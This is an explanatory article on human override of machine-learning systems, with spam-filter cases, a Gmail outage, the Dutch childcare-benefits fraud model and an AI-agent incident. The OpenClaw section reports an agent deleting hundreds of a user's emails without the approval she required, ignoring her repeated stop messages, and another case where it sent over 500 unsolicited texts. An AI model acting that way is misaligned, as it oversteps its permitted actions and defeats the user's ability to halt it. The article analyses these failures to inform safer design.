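# Human override of machine-learning systems in critical decisions, from email filters to driverless cars

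## How trained systems fail and what override means

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. Such software sorts email, flags card payments that look fraudulent, steers cars and marks suspicious patches on X-rays. *Human override* is a person's power to stop, reverse or replace a machine's decision. Designers of dangerous machinery have long provided it through manual controls and emergency stops. People disagree about whether machine learning needs more human control than older software did, in which uses, and for how long.

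A *trained system* (or learned system) is software whose behaviour comes from example data. In *hand-written* (or hard-coded) software, programmers write the rules. Many products mix the two. A driverless car, for example, may find pedestrians with a trained program and apply the brakes with a hand-written one.

### Examples in place of a specification

Suppose a company wants a program that finds pedestrians in camera images. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a pedestrian looks like. So people draw boxes around the pedestrians in many images, and a learning algorithm feeds those images to a neural network, which is in effect a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The algorithm computes a *loss*, a score for how wrong the network's output is, which rises when the network misses pedestrians, mislabels objects or puts boxes in the wrong place.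 It adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, and repeats. The loss rarely reaches zero, and even zero loss on the training images would not guarantee correct output on new images.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), written by a US expert committee, contrasts trained components with conventional engineering, where every component has a written functional specification. A trained component's specification is its set of examples. Nobody can collect an example of every possible camera image combined with every possible laser scan, so this specification is always incomplete. Engineers have to fill the gaps by assuming a kind of smoothness, in which an input between two known examples gets an answer between their two answers.

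That assumption can fail, and Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, has proposed a way to check it. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, takes two neighbouring examples, x₁ and x₂, and the learned function f. He slides from one example to the other in a proportion α between 0 and 1 and looks for the largest value of

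| f(αx₁ + (1−α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1−α)f(x₂)] |

One check measures the gap between what the network computes and what a straight line between the training examples would give. A large gap reveals a bulge or dip in the network's output where there was no example to constrain it, and engineers can then collect an example at that spot and retrain. The check looks good when the network has a single input. It is harder to apply to photographs, because blending two of them produces a double exposure rather than a scene halfway between them. Engineers therefore have to blend meaningful quantities, such as the positions and speeds of cars. The known methods for finding the largest gap also may not scale to big networks.

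Hand-written software is easier to examine than a trained system. A requirement such as a speed limit on a curve corresponds to lines of code that a reviewer can read and test. Christian Kästner writes in *Safety*, a chapter of his textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, that formal verification (mathematical proof about a program) can in principle guarantee that software behaves exactly as specified, though at substantial cost. Such a proof needs a formal statement of what the program should do, and none exists for whether an image contains a car. The National Academies also judged it impossible, as of the end of 2024, to find gaps in coverage by inspecting a large network's internals.

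Hand-written software can also be unsafe. A proof shows only that the software meets its specification. Accidents also come from wrong assumptions about the surroundings, or from parts that each work as specified but interact badly. A later section gives examples of explicit rules that worked as written and still hurt people.

Machine learning and safety-critical engineering work to very different standards. The National Academies give 97.0 percent as the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and an error rate of one in a billion as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. As a rough comparison, the photograph classifier's error rate is thirty million times that baseline. The comparison is rough because a car's sensors record the same pedestrian in many successive frames, and one misread frame need not cause a crash. The National Academies committee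 concludes that machine learning alone cannot close the gap, so the system around the trained component has to. The New Lines Institute's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a policy report of March 2026, names much the same obstacles to using machine learning where failures do harm: reliability, human interpretability and the ability to intervene.

### When the world departs from the data

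A system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, such as freeways by day in good weather. Engineers usually state these conditions in advance. An *out-of-distribution input* is a single input unlike anything in the training data. *Distribution shift* is a mismatch between the training data as a whole and the data the system receives in use. The National Academies trace this mismatch to three causes.

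The most obvious cause of failure is training data that doesn't cover all the conditions a system will encounter. A network that learned stop signs from clear photographs will have difficulty with signs in harsh conditions, even if the vehicle was designed to operate in those conditions (its operational design domain). In one example, a robot's success at grasping objects dropped drastically after changes to the scene or to the shape of its gripper.

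Simulation is another cause. Developers cannot stage enough real near-collisions, so they generate rare and dangerous scenes by computer, and these differ from the real ones.

The remaining cause of failure doesn't require any new kind of case. Training lowers the average error, but it tends to do so by getting common cases right at the expense of rare ones, so the average changes when the mix of cases does. A hypothetical system that errs on 1 percent of common cases and 30 percent of rare ones has an overall error rate of about 1.6 percent when rare cases make up 2 percent of the total. If they make up 20 percent, the rate rises to 6.8 percent, even though the system is the same. According to the committee, hospitals often have this problem when they use a system trained on a university hospital's images for military veterans or rural patients. Programs for diagnosing pneumonia or retinal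 disease also perform poorly on data from different hospitals or devices, as the National Academies report, and programs trained on one model of MRI scanner lose accuracy on another.

Learning theory provides statistical guarantees on a system's error, but only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Dietterich notes that the error can be arbitrarily large if the system operates mostly on inputs that the training data covered poorly.

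People sometimes cope better than trained systems with small changes. A drone controller that learned by trial and error beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second, then lost easily to human champions after the organisers altered the track slightly. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) used differences of this sort to make a general case for human judgement. A driver who sees a lane line half under snow, for example, infers where the rest of it runs. Cummings ranked tasks by uncertainty, from keeping within a lane to making sense of several conflicting road signs, and argued that machine learning suited the least uncertain tasks, while the most uncertain needed experience and judgement. Her list of what cars could not do dates from 2021 and is a poor guide to today's cars. Her idea that the need for a person rises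 with uncertainty remains more useful, though it does not explain how anyone is to know that uncertainty has risen.

A trained system can also give right answers for a wrong reason. Developers found that a program for telling bears from dogs was using background snow as critical evidence for "bear". Engineers call this a *shortcut*, a pattern that holds in the training data by accident. In *Planning for Mistakes*, another chapter of his textbook, Kästner describes early chess programs that reportedly learned from grandmasters' games that sacrificing the queen wins, because the sacrifice appeared so often in games that the grandmaster won. Ordinary testing can easily miss a shortcut. If the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, the snow is in both, and the shortcut raises the score. Engineers have to look for shortcuts deliberately, for instance by swapping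 the backgrounds and checking whether the answers change.

Many trained systems attach a confidence score to each answer, which can be used to accept high-scoring answers automatically and send only the doubtful ones to a person. This works when the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that of all the answers with a score of 99 percent, 99 in 100 are correct. But calibration assumes a particular mix of inputs. When the mix shifts, the scores can become wrong along with the answers, and errors with high scores then go through without human review. Language models, for example, have put made-up information into medical summaries in confident language.

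The percentages also mislead because a trained system's mistakes cluster. Kästner imagines an obstacle detector for a driverless train that is right 99.99 percent of the time but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. Running two copies would change nothing, since both would miss the same people. A second steel axle helps because axles break more or less at random, but even separate networks tend to share mistakes if they learned from the same data. Attackers can also exploit the pattern. Researchers have made a vision system read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign by putting a few stickers on it.

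### Detecting the unfamiliar

An obvious remedy for failures caused by unfamiliar inputs is a second program that recognises such inputs and calls a person or stops the machine. Some of these *novelty detectors* measure the distance from a new input to the nearest training example and raise an alarm when it is large. Others estimate how probable the input is, given the training data, and raise an alarm when the probability is low. Both kinds need a sensible notion of distance. Comparing the raw pixels of images is useless, so designers generally compare the features that the network has computed from each image.

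The National Academies describe deep networks as "lazy" because they learn to represent only the aspects of an image that the training task required. If a new kind of object differs from the familiar ones in some other respect, the network's features may not capture the difference, and the detector then cannot identify the object as new.

In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and then gave it images from the other four. Training had pulled the six known classes outwards from the centre of the network's feature space. Most of the unfamiliar images stayed near the centre, which a detector can use to flag them. Many others landed inside the clusters of known images, where they looked like ordinary members of a familiar class. Dietterich reports major improvements since networks began to learn from much larger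 and more varied data, but concludes that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty.

The detector is itself hard to test, because an engineer who has novel inputs will usually want to train on them, and then they are no longer novel. The best anyone can do is hold some back and hope that they resemble the surprises to come, which nobody can check before the system goes into service. Engineers must also choose how sensitive to make the detector. A more sensitive one misses fewer departures from the operational design domain but raises more false alarms. The detector may also rely on a trained component, for instance to recognise fog, and then it inherits that component's errors. Outside narrow applications, general-purpose AI has no defined operational design domain to depart from, as Dietterich observed in another talk, *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025).

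Roads and hospitals are what engineers call *open worlds*, where new vehicles and new diseases will turn up however carefully the designers drew the boundaries. For such places Dietterich adopts the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view of safety as a problem of control. Just as a thermostat holds a room at a steady temperature against draughts, something has to hold a system within safe limits against disturbances, which include budget cuts and staff reductions as well as novel objects. In Dietterich's account, that control comes from people in the organisations that build and run the system, and from regulators and elected officials. They continually watch for anomalies and near misses, work out the cause, collect new data and have the system retrained or redesigned.

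One of Dietterich's examples shows why this work is hard to automate. A car must keep two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps aside, so the car's log records a gap of more than two metres and no problem. To recognise the near miss, someone has to ask what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still. Dietterich thinks AI tools can take over part of this work, using formal methods for reasoning about cause and effect. But if he is right about the present division of labour, human oversight includes a good deal of work done weeks after the event, as well as emergency intervention.

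### What testing can show

If a system goes through years of testing without a failure, it may hardly matter that nobody can read its parameters.

After N independent trials without a failure, one can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/N. This is the *rule of three*. To derive it, let p be the unknown chance of failure in one trial, so that the chance of N trials with no failure is (1−p)^N. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1−p is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read of a complication rate of zero, since a hundred operations without a complication are compatible with a true risk of 3 percent.

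To show that a driverless car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, testers need to drive about 300 million miles without a death. Dietterich gives one death in 100 million hours as an acceptable risk for an automated lorry on a freeway. To demonstrate that through road tests alone, a thousand lorries would have to run day and night for about 34 years without killing anyone.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked the sum through for American roads, where people had died at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Their results depend heavily on what the testers want to show:

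| Aim, at 95 percent confidence | Miles needed | Time with 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than the human rate, if no one dies in testing | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate known to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Death rate shown to be lower, if it is really 20 percent below the human rate (80 percent chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 500 years |
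| Injury rate no higher than the human rate, if no one is hurt in testing | 3.9 million | 2 months |

Google's test fleet, the largest of its day, had then driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe through test driving before release. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since covered hundreds of millions of driverless miles, largely by carrying passengers, and the section on driverless cars discusses that record. As the last row of the table shows, road testing can settle questions about common, milder harms within months, but it takes longest to measure rare and fatal ones.

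A result of 3/N is the highest rate that the evidence does not rule out, and the true rate may be far lower. The paper *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. The bound can also be too low, because it assumes that future trials resemble past ones. A software update or a move to a snowier city weakens the evidence by an amount that the formula does not measure.

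Engineers can also search for failures in simulation. In one study of a program that detects runways, random sampling found a failure in about 0.6 percent of cases, while a search aimed at suspect regions found one in 57.2 percent. Weighting each case by its likelihood in real operation still gave an estimate of the overall chance of failure, 0.58 percent. Such methods make each test much more informative, but they depend on the simulator being faithful, so the second cause of distribution shift applies here too.

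### Override, fail-safes and the human's place

A trained system will sometimes be wrong, occasionally without warning, and testing cannot rule out the rarest errors. How a person can respond depends on their role in the decision.

With a *human in the loop*, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. For example, a program marks a possible tumour, and a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when a driver supervises a car that steers itself. Many designs combine the two. Kästner's driverless train runs by itself most of the time but refers the decision to an operator when an obstacle has not moved for twenty seconds.

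When a system needs human approval before it acts, people who face too many prompts start to click them away. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can turn approval into a formality. Studies cited by the National Academies found that human monitoring also breaks down as tasks become more complex and as each person supervises more robots.

Override can even cause an accident. In *Planning for Mistakes*, Kästner describes how a train door might trap a passenger. Either the camera system misses the passenger and the door's pressure sensor also fails, or an operator switches off both protections with a manual override.

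A *fail-safe* is a design that moves a system to a low-harm state when the system fails or is uncertain, without needing anyone's attention. Leveson gives the example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make a burst less likely but more violent, whereas a valve that releases gas at high pressure prevents the burst. A system can reach a low-harm state without stopping completely. A train that loses its laser scanner can continue slowly using its cameras, and a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down and examine it more closely. Some fail-safes use a *runtime monitor*, a separate program that checks the system and intervenes when the system is about to cross a limit. Aircraft engineers have taken this approach furthest, with programs that take control away from a trained one.

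Designers also have to choose what happens when a check fails or cannot reach an answer. A system *fails open* if it lets the action proceed with a warning, as when an email filter delivers a doubtful message under a banner, and *fails closed* if it blocks the action, as when the filter withholds the message. Which one is fail-safe depends on the action. Failing closed worsens the consequences of every *false positive*, a harmless case wrongly flagged. A genuine job offer may never arrive, or a traveller's card may stop working abroad. For a breathing machine, blocking the action could kill the patient.

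What override means also depends on whether anyone can undo the result. Someone who dislikes a smart thermostat's choice can turn the dial and soon be comfortable again. A seller wrongly blocked by a fraud detector can appeal to a human reviewer. A death in a driverless car collision cannot be undone.

This suggests that trained systems need human override most where errors are severe and irreversible, a claim that the cases in the following sections will test. People can correct minor, reversible mistakes afterwards, and developers can learn from them. But someone has to catch severe, irreversible mistakes beforehand, and the rule of three means that a test record with no errors cannot show that none will occur.

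Human override depends on a person having time to act. People can correct a reversible error once they notice it, but an irreversible one may be over in a second, before a supervisor has looked up, and in that case a fail-safe could be more useful than any override. Judging the value of override therefore takes more than a count of the disasters in which a machine was wrong. It also requires checking, in each case, whether a person had the time and information to do better, and whether the people who did step in made things better or worse.

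## Email filtering

People have more time to correct a machine's mistakes in email filtering than in most uses of machine learning. A genuine message sent to the spam folder usually stays there for days or weeks, and the recipient can move it back with a click, so most mistakes do little harm. Serious ones tend to happen when somebody has removed the chance to correct them, or when a program acts on the mailbox faster than its owner can react.

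### How a filter scores a message

A trained spam filter learns from messages that people have already sorted into spam and genuine mail. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) described one of the earliest. The program checked which words a message contained, whether it used any of about 35 telltale phrases such as "be over 21", and about 20 other features, including the type of address it came from and the share of symbols in the subject line. It kept the 500 features that best distinguished spam from genuine mail and counted how often each occurred in both.

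To score a new message, the filter combines these counts using Bayes' theorem. In its simplest form, known as *naive Bayes*, the calculation treats every feature as a separate piece of evidence:

odds of spam = (share of spam ÷ share of genuine mail) × (frequency of feature 1 in spam ÷ its frequency in genuine mail) × (the same for feature 2) × …

Suppose a fifth of someone's mail is spam, so the odds that a new message is spam start at 1 to 4. If the message contains the word "free", which is ten times as common in this person's spam as in their genuine mail, the odds rise to 2.5 to 1. If its subject line also ends in "!!!!", which is forty times as common in spam, the odds rise to 100 to 1, a probability of about 99 percent.

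The method is called naive because it treats features as independent, which they rarely are. Advertisements that contain the word "free" also tend to contain exclamation marks, so the calculation counts much the same evidence twice and produces a score that is too extreme. For this reason, Sahami and colleagues doubted that their probabilities were accurate. They trained the filter on 2,593 messages that one user had received over a year, then tested it on the 222 that arrived the following week, flagging only those with a score above 99.9 percent. The filter caught 36 of the 45 junk messages but also flagged 3 of the 177 genuine ones: two news stories about the search-engine business and a piece of spam that a correspondent had forwarded with a comment. With calibrated scores, fewer than one in a thousand flagged messages should have been genuine, but 3 of the 39 were. The sample covers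 only one week of one person's mail, but the gap is large.

Spammers also adapt to the filter, since they can test their messages against it and rewrite whatever it catches. In the example above, a spammer who adds "meeting" and "agenda", each ten times as common in genuine mail, lowers the odds that the message is spam from 100:1 to 1:1. This is called keyword stuffing. In 2023, Google's security blog listed it among the attacks spammers use on Gmail's classifier, along with invisible characters and homoglyphs, which are letters from other alphabets that look like the familiar ones. A reader sees "free" with a Cyrillic "e" as the same word, but a filter that counts words treats it as a new word.

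As a result, the distribution of messages keeps shifting. In 2023, Google responded with a new way of turning text into numbers, designed to tolerate misspelled and doctored words. It raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38 percent and cut false positives by 19.4 percent. Hand-written rules handled these shifts worse because people had to keep rewriting them. A trained filter can learn from new examples, many of which come from users marking messages as spam. Each time a user does this, it corrects one decision and may also influence later ones.

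### The cost of each mistake

A score of 99 percent does not settle what to do with a message. That depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the message is spam, C_fp the cost of losing a genuine message (a false positive), and C_fn the cost of letting spam through (a false negative). Filtering the message is a mistake only if it is genuine, so the expected cost of filtering is (1−p) × C_fp. Delivering it is a mistake only if it is spam, at an expected cost of p × C_fn. Filtering is the cheaper choice when

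(1−p) × C_fp < p × C_fn

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

The threshold depends only on how much worse it is to lose a genuine message than to see a piece of spam. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 999/1000, or 0.999. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. A message with a spam score of 99 percent should therefore reach the inbox under the higher threshold but be filtered out under the lower one.

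Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues (2000), in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, based these ratios on what happens to a message after the filter catches it. They considered 999 reasonable for a filter that deletes suspected spam. Their example for a ratio of 9 was a filter that returns the message with an apology and asks the sender to answer a riddle that would defeat automated senders, then resend the message to a private address. For a filter that only flags messages and leaves them in the inbox, they considered the two mistakes about equally bad.

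They also proposed a measure called the *total cost ratio*, which compares the cost of having no filter with the cost of the filter's mistakes. It equals the number of spam messages divided by (λ × genuine messages blocked + spam messages delivered), where λ is the cost ratio C_fp/C_fn. A value below 1 means the user would be better off without the filter. The table applies this measure to the one-week trial by Sahami and colleagues.

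| What happens to suspected spam | Cost ratio | Threshold | Total cost ratio in the one-week trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter deletes it | 999 | 0.999 | 0.015 |
| The filter returns it to the sender | 9 | 0.9 | 1.25 |
| The filter flags it and leaves it in the inbox | 1 | 0.5 | 3.75 |

With the same 12 mistakes, the filter is far worse than no filter in the top row and well worth having in the bottom row. The figures are rough, because the trial used the 0.999 threshold throughout and the user did not much care about the three genuine messages, so a cost ratio of 999 is surely too high for them. But another early test came out the same way. In *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, 98.8 percent of the messages a trained filter blocked were spam, yet the filter scored only 0.15 at a cost ratio of 999.

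A way to undo mistakes, usually a spam folder, can help the user more than a considerable improvement in accuracy. If the folder makes filtering out a legitimate message only 9 times as harmful as letting spam through, rather than 999 times, the filter can act on much weaker evidence, catch more spam and still do less harm. The actual reduction depends on the recipient, because a misfiled message is only briefly delayed for someone who checks the folder every day but effectively deleted for someone who never opens it.

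The rule also assumes that the filter's designers know how much harm losing a message would cause. A filter estimates how likely a message is to be spam, but it generally does not identify whether the message is a newsletter or a court order with a deadline.

### The Florida court order

In 2014 a Florida trial court ordered the Emerald Coast Utilities Authority to pay the other side's legal fees in a dispute over the compulsory purchase of land. ABA Journal's *Law firm's automatic deletion of spam emails* put the sum at up to $1 million, citing a local newspaper. The authority's law firm, Odom & Barlow, said it did not receive the order until the deadline for an appeal had passed. It asked the court to reissue the order to allow a new appeal period. The trial judge refused, and a state appeals court upheld the refusal in *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (2017).

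According to the opinion, someone configured the built-in filter on the firm's new mail server in 2011, about two months after it was installed, to delete suspected spam permanently without telling the recipient. William Hankins, the firm's computer consultant, advised against this. He considered the filter very unreliable and warned that it could delete genuine mail. He recommended paying an outside company to handle spam, but Richard Barlow, one of the firm's lawyers, rejected the idea because of the cost.

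The court clerk's office emailed the order to the firm at 7:28 p.m. on March 20, 2014. According to the office's log, the firm's server accepted the messages with no error or bounce. One expert compared this exchange between servers to putting a letter in a mailbox. Someone had set the firm's server to keep no logs, to save disk space, and it made no backups. Another expert searched the server and five workstations and found neither the emails nor any sign that somebody had destroyed them. He could say only that the server had more likely than not received them.

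The evidence therefore established that the clerk had sent the order and that it had probably arrived. Hankins testified that the filter could possibly have deleted it as spam, but three years after the order was sent, even experts could not say whether it had. The opinion also leaves open whether the filter was a trained system or a set of hand-written rules, so the case is weak evidence about machine learning. It does show the risk of a filter whose decisions are both final and invisible, since nobody at the firm could have overruled a deletion they did not know about.

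The clerk had sent the order to both a primary and a secondary address, but the same server handled both, so the second copy offered little protection against a fault there. While the parties waited for the ruling, a paralegal on the other side checked the court's website every three weeks. The other side had also suggested jointly requesting a hearing to make sure the case had not been forgotten, but Barlow had refused. The Florida District Court of Appeal held that Odom & Barlow would have learned of the order in time with a similar routine. Florida law can excuse a lawyer's neglect when a system has "gone awry", but the court found that the trial judge could conclude that the firm had made a "conscious decision to use a defective email system" to save money.

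A spam folder might not have saved the appeal. If the filter was to blame, the folder would have kept the order, but someone would have had to look there to find it. The opinion cites a federal appeals court that in 2010 refused to excuse lawyers whose notice had gone to a spam folder, and a Florida federal court that reached a similar result in 2015 because the lawyers could have checked the docket.

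In November 2026, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler predicted in *Blame My AI Agent* that people would start apologising that their AI agent did not flag a message (Siegler, 2026). He called this the successor to "dog ate my homework". A federal court in Alabama had made the same comparison in 2011, about a lawyer who blamed his email for a missed motion. If judges keep taking this view, people will remain responsible for their inboxes even when better software manages them.

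### Political mail and the sender's position

A spam folder lets the recipient overrule the filter, but the sender usually cannot and may not know that a message was filtered, which is part of why filtering is political. On August 28, 2025, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, wrote to the head of Google's parent company about reports that Gmail blocked Republican fundraising emails and let similar Democratic ones through. He warned that such treatment could count as an unfair or deceptive practice under consumer law (FTC, 2025). He relied on press reports and complaints and did not include a test of the filter.

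Google replied that its filters use objective signals, such as how often people mark a sender's mail as spam, and apply them to all senders regardless of ideology. Axios' *Scoop*, which carried the reply, also reported that the agency was not announcing an investigation. The Federal Election Commission had dismissed a complaint of bias in 2023, and a federal judge dismissed another later that year, though he called it a "close case".

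Some independent evidence supports an innocent explanation. Spam researchers maintain *spamtraps*, addresses that no real person uses, to catch senders who harvest addresses or buy lists. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, hit one company's traps almost four times as often as its Democratic counterpart ActBlue in the last week of July 2025. A neutral filter would therefore probably block more of WinRed's mail. However, the traps measure how the two platforms send email, not how Gmail treats messages that are otherwise alike. To settle that, someone would have to send matched messages from senders with matched reputations and check which ones reach the inbox.

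### Gmail's outage of January 2026

On January 24, 2026, Gmail delivered a large amount of mail without fully checking it for spam. The systems around the spam classifier had failed; the classifier had not misclassified the messages. Almost any large computer service could fail in the same way.

According to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026), a temporary error occurred at 5:02 a.m. Pacific time in one of the components that analyse incoming messages. When a check fails, Gmail's software tries again, which is sensible if the fault is brief and few checks are affected. But retries also add load. If every failed check leads to three more attempts, for example, a service that normally receives 100 requests a second can receive 400. It falls further behind, more checks fail, and those failures produce more retries, so the loop can continue after the original error has gone. In Gmail's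 case, the loop overwhelmed several systems for hours, and spam checks failed at a high rate for 4 hours and 53 minutes.

When its filtering failed, Gmail still delivered the affected messages, with the banner "Gmail hasn't scanned this message for spam, unverified senders, or harmful software." Some mail arrived up to about ten minutes late, and some promotional messages lacked their usual labels. Google reported that no email was lost.

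The threshold rule supports that choice. When a filter cannot examine a message, it can use only the overall share of spam in the mail, and it should deliver the message unless that share is above the threshold. Holding everything back would have left the affected users without email for up to five hours, and some of them were presumably waiting for something urgent. But delivering the mail meant that users had to spot spam and harmful messages themselves. Google's first public notice, which asked them to be especially careful, came about three and a half hours after the problem started. The number of people who clicked on something harmful in the meantime is unknown.

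Automated monitoring alerted Google's engineers within ten minutes, and they overrode the system by adding computing capacity, switching off some functions, including one message-analysis feature, and limiting the retries. Recovery still took more than four and a half hours from the alert. During that time, the banner provided the protection, without requiring a decision from an engineer. Google has since promised better emergency controls for adjusting traffic by hand, and software that sheds less important work first when the system is overloaded. The failure was in ordinary hand-written code, which needed a person with an override as much as a trained system would have.

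### The OpenClaw inbox incident

A spam filter moves messages, while an *AI agent*, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, can also write, send and delete them. Some companies expect agents to replace much of what people do in an inbox. The software company Notion gave this as its reason for closing its email product, according to Stan (2026) in *Notion Mail shuts down as AI agents make the traditional inbox obsolete*.

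In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but this time the agent started removing hundreds of messages. Willison (2026) reproduced her account and screenshots, which show the agent running one command after another to clear out old mail. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03, in capitals, "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on and ended its processes.

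Yue said that the agent had lost her instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. When a conversation nears the limit, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary, a step known as *compaction*. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the full conversation stays on disk and only the text that the model receives next changes. By default, OpenClaw does not notify the user. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary apparently left out the rule about approval. The move to the real inbox was a distribution shift in the size of the task. Weeks of success on the test inbox could not have revealed the problem, because that inbox was too small for it to arise.

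The agent's later answer to Yue fits this explanation poorly. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes it as saying "Yes, I remember. And I violated it" when she asked whether it remembered her rule. But her question had restated the rule, and a language model's account of its own past behaviour is poor evidence of what caused it. The evidence for the episode consists of Yue's posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer raised the possibility that it was not real. Within days, however, OpenClaw's developers changed the software in ways that closely match her account.

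Those changes also explain why her messages had so little effect. OpenClaw has a short list of phrases that end a task at once. An ordinary program checks each incoming message against the list, so the model does not decide whether to stop. PC Gamer reported that the single word "stop" would apparently have worked, and that Yue never sent it by itself. OpenClaw then added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list, along with stop words in other languages, and began accepting stop phrases with exclamation marks (OpenClaw release notes, 2026). OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now also lists "stop don't do anything". By default, any other message sent during a task goes to the model as guidance, which it may or may not follow.

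Yue was therefore relying on the agent to stop itself when she needed to cut it off. A request works only if the model receives it, interprets it correctly and acts on it, and the fault that makes an override necessary may also prevent one of those steps. Ending the processes on the computer did not depend on the model. The stop phrases are almost as independent because a separate program enforces them, but they fail if a frightened user picks the wrong words. A longer list of phrases reduces that risk, but a large stop button that works from the phone would reduce it more because users would not have to remember any wording.

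The same distinction applies to her original instruction. "Wait for my approval" was a sentence in the agent's context, and compaction could remove it. If her email account had let the agent read messages but not delete them, the agent could not have deleted anything even after losing the rule. The agent later said it had saved the rule to its memory, but this was only more text for the model to read. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, discussed the case at an industry conference in March and called for full audits of what agents do, so that companies cannot simply blame the algorithm (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). An audit would have answered the Florida court's question about the missing order, but it would not have stopped Yue's agent at 6:01.

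The damage may have been smaller than the headlines suggested. The agent reported that it had "bulk-trashed and archived" Yue's messages, and email services generally let users recover archived mail and, for a time, mail in the trash. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, had a worse problem when he gave OpenClaw access to his text messages. The Daily Star, citing Bloomberg, says the agent sent more than 500 unsolicited messages to his contacts. Because a text cannot be undone once someone has read it, it makes sense to let an agent that can do both archive freely but require approval before it sends anything.

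## Fraud flagging

A fraud-detection model can be right about most claims and still wrong about most of the ones it flags. Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 claims, 1 percent of them fraudulent, and its model catches 80 percent of the fraudulent claims but wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. The model would flag 800 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
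|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| All claims | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,750 flags, 4,950 (86 percent) concern honest people. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more flags than catching most of the frauds. If the share of fraud among all claims, called the *base rate*, were 10 percent instead of 1 percent, only 36 percent of the same model's flags would be wrong. Email filters rarely have this problem because spam is common.

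The model is still useful. Of the 5,750 claims it flags, 800 are fraudulent, while a random sample of the same size would contain about 58 frauds. The harm to honest people depends on what happens after a flag. If it starts a short check that reliably clears them, 4,950 honest people lose a little time. If reviewers wrongly confirm one in ten of those flags, the office accuses 495 honest people of fraud. If a flag automatically stops payments, all 4,950 lose income before anyone has looked at their case.

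### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, a fraud flag stopped childcare benefit payments. The Dutch state reimburses parents who work or study for part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for families with high incomes to 96 percent for those with low incomes. About 583,000 households received the benefit when the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the scheme. The tax authority, which runs the scheme, pays in advance and calculates the entitlement later, so a family can owe money at the end of the year without having done anything wrong.

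In 2013 the tax authority began to use a trained system called the *risk classification model*. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked. Its developers compared past applications that had proved correct with those that had proved incorrect, and used several dozen risk factors to tell them apart. A new application received points for each factor that applied to it, with some factors adding more than others, so applications that resembled earlier incorrect ones got higher risk scores. The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. The model also had self-learning elements, so its behaviour could change with new cases without a programmer rewriting it.

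The score estimated the risk that an application was inaccurate, a much broader category than fraud. A parent who forgot to sign a contract had submitted an inaccurate application. But the official who reviewed it could label the parent a fraudster, however small the error.

One of the risk factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without it received higher scores. The government told Amnesty that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this, and its reasoning is hard to fault, since a model that adds points for not being Dutch scores people by nationality, even if it treats all foreign nationalities alike. The data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was discriminatory and also unnecessary, because less intrusive methods existed. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for privacy violations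 in the affair, according to the Dutch tax publisher Nextens.

A system that learns from past cases can also carry over officials' old suspicions. If officials had checked immigrants' applications more closely than others, they would have found more errors in them, and the data would have made immigrants look riskier even if everyone made mistakes equally often. If applications with low risk scores were then approved automatically, nobody would check them for the errors that could correct this impression.

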